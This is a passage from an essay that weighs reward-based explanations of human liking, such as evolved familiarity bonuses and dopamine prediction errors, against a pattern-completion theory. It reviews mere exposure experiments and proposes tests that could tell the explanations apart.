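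In 2026 they left this question open. They started with an adult who already has a culture, and didn't say how much of that adult comes from nature and how much from upbringing. They accepted that their approach explains less about the origins of culture and child development, and thought this was worth it for a richer account of adult social life. This is a reasonable choice for their purpose, but it means the theories partly explain different things.

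If natural selection shaped the network that a baby starts with, the pattern-completion theory would have a slow process too. It already has different speeds within a lifetime, since a new instruction can change behaviour at once, while habits that have become part of p change only with repetition. So a second timescale does not clearly make one theory more complex than the other.

### Are two speeds an epicycle?

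A theorist who says that selection shaped rewards is using a process for which there is independent evidence. Breeding made Garland's mice run farther and probably changed how rewarding they found running. The astronomers, by contrast, added epicycles only because the planets' positions required them.

But evidence for selection in general doesn't show that selection produced any particular reward. The familiarity formula has three adjustable numbers, b, q and d, and fitting it to the experiments seems to require special rules for unpleasant smells and consecutive repetitions. The comparison with epicycles is fair here. Psychologists could answer this criticism by estimating the numbers from one set of pictures, then using the same values to predict how much people will like a different set. If the numbers had to change for every experiment, the formula would only describe the results.

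The evidence for selection is also weaker when the slow process is cultural, as in Yaman and colleagues' model.

### Dopamine

Findings about dopamine are easier to explain with reward than without it. In an influential 1997 paper, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. If the animal expects 4 units of reward and receives 6, the signal is +2. The learners in Yaman and colleagues' model use the same difference to update their values. Reward theories therefore assign a specific function to dopamine activity, which researchers can measure.

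Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't immediately suggest a role for dopamine, but they say it offers other links with the brain. If p is too weak, the failure resembles a loss of general knowledge, and if its reasoning goes wrong, the failure resembles poor planning. They think these interpretations may be just as useful. However, the interpretations don't explain the dopamine signal. A supporter could propose that dopamine helps to train p by marking prediction errors, but would then need to explain why the signal depends on how good the outcome is and not only on how surprising it is.

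### Telling the explanations apart

Although both theories can fit the general facts, particular versions of them make different predictions. Suppose that a child hears the same folk song every evening and comes to like it:

| Explanation | What made the child like the song | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity bonus | Hearing it often without coming to harm | Play another song just as often, with nothing pleasant happening |
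| Association with a reward | Hearing it before supper | Play the song at other times |
| Internalised approval | Parents who praised the child for singing it | Have the parents praise a different song |
| Pattern completion | Seeing themselves as part of a family that likes folk music | Change which group the child identifies with |

Experiments on awareness have not clearly separated the first explanation from the last. If people come to like pictures they never noticed, they can't be drawing conclusions from remembering them. Some psychologists reported such liking, and even found a larger effect for pictures shown too briefly to notice. But Fox and Burns, in *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, found no effect for unrecognised items in three experiments. *Exposure Is Not Enough* points out that earlier comparisons had shown the unnoticed pictures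 for less time than the noticed ones. When the times were equal, only the pictures that people noticed became more likeable.

In the six experiments reported in *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, people came to like letters, invented words and abstract images more when they mentally rehearsed them. This is easier to explain if liking depends on memory. But it doesn't rule out an evolved bonus for familiarity, because an animal can't count encounters it doesn't notice.

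Animals are a problem for an explanation based on language and identity. Zajonc describes young ravens that flee from a new object, watch it for hours and only gradually approach. He also cites Robert Cairns's conclusion that animals become attached to whatever they have spent time with. Fading wariness could explain the attraction to familiar things in both ravens and people. The pattern-completion theory is about people, so its supporters would need to extend it to animals or explain them separately.

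However, another of Zajonc's findings suggests how pattern completion could produce his results. He asked 100 students to choose the more favourable word in each of 154 pairs of opposites, such as "honest" and "dishonest". In 82 per cent of the pairs, the word most students chose was also the more common one. Someone who has learned from language that common words tend to mean good things might therefore guess that an often-repeated "Turkish" word means something good, without any reward for familiarity.

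Researchers could test this by teaching people an invented language in which the most common words have unpleasant meanings, then showing them new words from that language, some often and some rarely, and asking how much they like each one. If people are completing a pattern, they should like the frequent words less, whereas an evolved familiarity bonus should still make them like those words more.
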